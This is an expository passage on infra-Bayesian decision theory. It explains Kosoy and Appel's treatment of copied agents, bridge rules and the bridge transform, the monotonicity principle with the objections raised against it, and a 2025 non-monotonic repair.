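| Share that remember state 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Robots that alternate between tossing and pressing the first button find that tosses lead to state 0 two thirds of the time, or one third if they use the second button instead. So the probability of an observation depends on what the robot does *afterwards*, which no ordinary environment allows. A Bayesian robot can have the exact physical rule among its hypotheses, so that realizability holds for the physical world, and still have no environment that matches what robots like it will remember. Kosoy concludes that copying produces a Newcomb-like problem, which Bayesian reinforcement learners most probably can't learn.

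Kosoy's solution uses Nirvana with a reward of 1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the robots' policy up to then. A simulation runs the whole population under that policy until time n and picks one robot at random, and the agent receives that robot's observations one by one. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, it goes to Nirvana. It also goes there after time n, so Murphy gains little by picking an early n. If landing in state 0 is worth 1 and landing in state 1 is worth 0, the first button gives a patient robot about 2/3 per toss and the second about 1/3. The robot therefore presses the first button, which raises the average over robots but doesn't change the coin's odds. Kosoy notes that the argument works for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so using the theory doesn't require deciding how to count minds.

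### One policy in, one history out

This solution represents copying in a belief function by describing only one robot at a time. The agent supplies one policy and receives one history, and the result does not record how many robots there are.

All three types of hypothesis, even acausal ones, are Cartesian in the sense that the agent is a policy on one side of a boundary and receives a single stream of observations from the other.

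Death doesn't fit this form well. If every robot has died by time n, there is no history to pick. A designer could add an observation that means "dead", but the policy would then have to specify actions for a dead robot. When Appel compared outside and first-person hypotheses in 2021, he asked, but did not answer, what happens to the agent's own view if the outside description allows the agent to die.

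Deleting memories is awkward to represent because it shortens a history, and Kosoy's worked-out model of the robots doesn't include it. To add it, she would make a robot's memory part of its state and have the policy respond to the current memory.

The absent-minded driver has the same problem on a small scale. In the usual version, he receives 0 for turning off at the first exit, 4 for turning off at the second and 1 for driving past both. Diffractor and Vanessa mention him as an agent without a coin, who can either turn off whenever he sees an exit and receive 0, or never turn off and receive 1. With a coin that makes him drive on two thirds of the time, he would average 4/3. Their treatment of random devices covers the difference between 1 and 4/3, but not his forgetfulness. He could always earn 4 if he could tell the exits apart.

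Kosoy later gave a way to include the driver. Repeating a problem normally lets an agent learn its rules, but a driver who forgets every exit learns nothing from repetition. She therefore gives him a small probability ε of remembering each exit, and lets him always remember whether he reached the right destination. Omega makes the decisions at the exits he forgets by simulating him. This is an ordinary problem with a predictor, and an infra-Bayesian agent learns the best policy for it, but with a learning penalty proportional to 1/ε.

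### Asking which programs the world runs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives up the boundary and uses hypotheses that describe the physical world without singling out the agent.

Their main complaint is that Cartesian hypotheses make the wrong things simple. The laws of physics don't specify what an agent's camera will show, so the agent must add *bridge rules* that translate physical states into observations. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera, turning every pixel black. The hypothesis "physics is normal until every pixel turns black, and then a constant of nature doubles" is only slightly longer than normal physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of an observation. A Cartesian agent therefore takes it seriously. A physical law with the same exception would be absurdly long, because it would have to describe the very complicated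 arrangement of matter that makes up a camera under a towel. A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't credit the theory of evolution for explaining how such agents arise.

A physicalist hypothesis jointly describes the physical world and the outputs of a list of programs. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about outputs it hasn't worked out. If a computer in the world runs one of the programs, the hypothesis links that program's output to the physical world, because what appears on the screen depends on the output.

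The agent uses this link to tell which programs the world runs. A program is running if the physical world would look different had its output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a faulty screen shows a 1 with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions over what the screen shows overlap by 0.3 on 1 and by 0.1 on 0, which makes 0.4 in total. So with probability 0.4, the screen could be showing the same thing whatever the output is, and the program is running with probability at least 0.6.

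The *bridge transform* does this for all the programs at once. Let y be a complete assignment of outputs to programs and x a physical state. A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions (weights that add up to at most 1) over pairs (y, x). The transform adds α, the set of assignments that the physical facts leave open. The world has carried out the multiplication 7 × 9 somewhere if every assignment in α gives 63 for it, but not if the assignments disagree.

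A contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform if y is always in α and θ passes a test for every function s from assignments to assignments. The test replaces each y with s(y), drops the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignores α. θ passes if the result belongs to Θ. This ensures that α leaves an output open only if the agent's hypothesis allows that output to change while the physical state stays the same.

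None of this works with ordinary probability distributions. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, no assignment in α can have a different answer, so the sum counts as running whatever the world is like. Kosoy points out that with a single distribution instead of a set, almost every program would count as running.

### Finding the agent

The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history and returns an action, so it can search for itself in a hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gave Filan the example of a red room. The agent supposes that its program returns "raise the left hand" when the agent sees a red room, and then that it returns "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the agent's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

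A world may run the program on both a red room and a green room, creating two copies with different experiences. A world may also not run the program at all. Under that hypothesis the agent's choice makes no difference, so the agent can ignore the hypothesis when choosing. Hypotheses that explain the agent's existence therefore gain influence over what it does.

Identical copies, however, count only once. Kosoy thinks there is no answer to whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, contains more copies of an AI. So ten robots with the same memories are a single computation, and copying alone would no longer make c more common. The forgetful driver also becomes easy to describe. At both exits the world runs the same program on the same input, so he makes one decision that takes effect in two places.

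To compare policies, the agent supposes its program follows each one in turn. But somebody might run the program on a false memory, including a memory of something it would never do. If the agent had to plan for such cases, it could never trust its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy only to *real* histories. A history is real if the world also ran the program on each earlier part of it, and the program chose the actions the history records. They describe this condition as tentative.

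Rewards also depend on which programs run and what they output. The agent can then care about people it never observes, if it values the computations that make up their lives. But it must value a simulation of a happy life as much as the life itself.

Kosoy and Appel prove that translating a causal hypothesis into this form preserves the value of every policy. Translating a pseudocausal hypothesis can change these values. A predictor may have to simulate the agent in a situation that never arises, such as being asked for $100 when the coin has landed tails. A selfish physicalist agent counts this simulation as an experience of its own.

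### Why no computation can count as bad

In the 2021 theory, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that one isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations, perhaps at a scale smaller than any known particle. Murphy may therefore add any program to those the agent knows about. If the agent would rather a program didn't run, Murphy assumes it is already running, so nothing the agent does can make that worse.

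Suppose an agent values a happy life and wants to prevent a life of suffering. The second column shows the values it is meant to have, and the third shows the values it acts on.

| Lives known to be running | Intended value | Lowest value after Murphy adds programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Happy life | 1 | 0.5 |
| Life of suffering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Creating the life of suffering does not change the third column, so the agent would do it for any benefit, however small. This is the *monotonicity principle*, which holds that running more programs can never make things worse. It implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome and that, for a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death.

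Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have preferences that violate the principle, and they list four possible responses. The first, which they find most plausible, is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, because evolution never required it. The second is that something is wrong with the mathematics. The third is that an agent can never be sure what follows its own death, and giving any weight to an afterlife makes death better than the worst case. A person who prefers death to suffering might then have an unusual prior rather than forbidden values. The fourth is to accept the principle.

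They also argue that an AI with a monotone version of a person's values would do little harm in practice, because it would go wrong mainly when every option was terrible. Kosoy adds that creating suffering uses up resources that could have created happiness. But a critic's example shows that this argument fails when suffering is a by-product of something the agent wants.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes an agent that can create a person and torture him for a hundred years, after which a child will get an ice cream. The argument assumes only that each further identical case of torture matters less than the last. Suppose n cases are as bad as √n. The first case then adds 1 to the total harm. But an agent that knows nothing about the inside of quarks must assume that they are full of such cases. If there are already a trillion, one more adds only 0.0000005,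 which is less than the value of an ice cream, so the agent chooses the torture. Murphy doesn't fill the quarks with ice creams too, because those would be good. The paper concludes that the problem lies in infra-Bayesianism itself and not just in its physicalist form.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the principle with a suitable prior. If it gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that quarks contain no hidden victims, it loses at least 0.01 in utility from the torture, so it won't accept the torture in exchange for an ice cream worth 0.001. The 2021 bridge transform never permits that hypothesis, so the objection is much more serious for physicalism.

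### A repair and its cost

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) sets out a way Kosoy later found to remove the principle. The new *conservative* bridge transform starts from the members of the old one in which α is as large as possible, then adds only what is needed to make a valid hypothesis. A program now runs only if the physical description requires it. The agent in the table can be certain that nobody is suffering, so it can act on its intended values.

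The drawback is that learning something can now add possibilities instead of only removing them. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and the world has a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running, because the state is the same for either output. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had ruled out. The old transform allowed for both possibilities from the start.

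Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but were reluctant to make it because they expected that losing this property would damage the agent's ability to learn. No one knows yet whether it does, because physicalist agents have no learning theory, or even an agreed definition of regret. Any guarantees would also have to assume that the agent's memory is uncorrupted, which is not true of robots whose memories the environment can delete.
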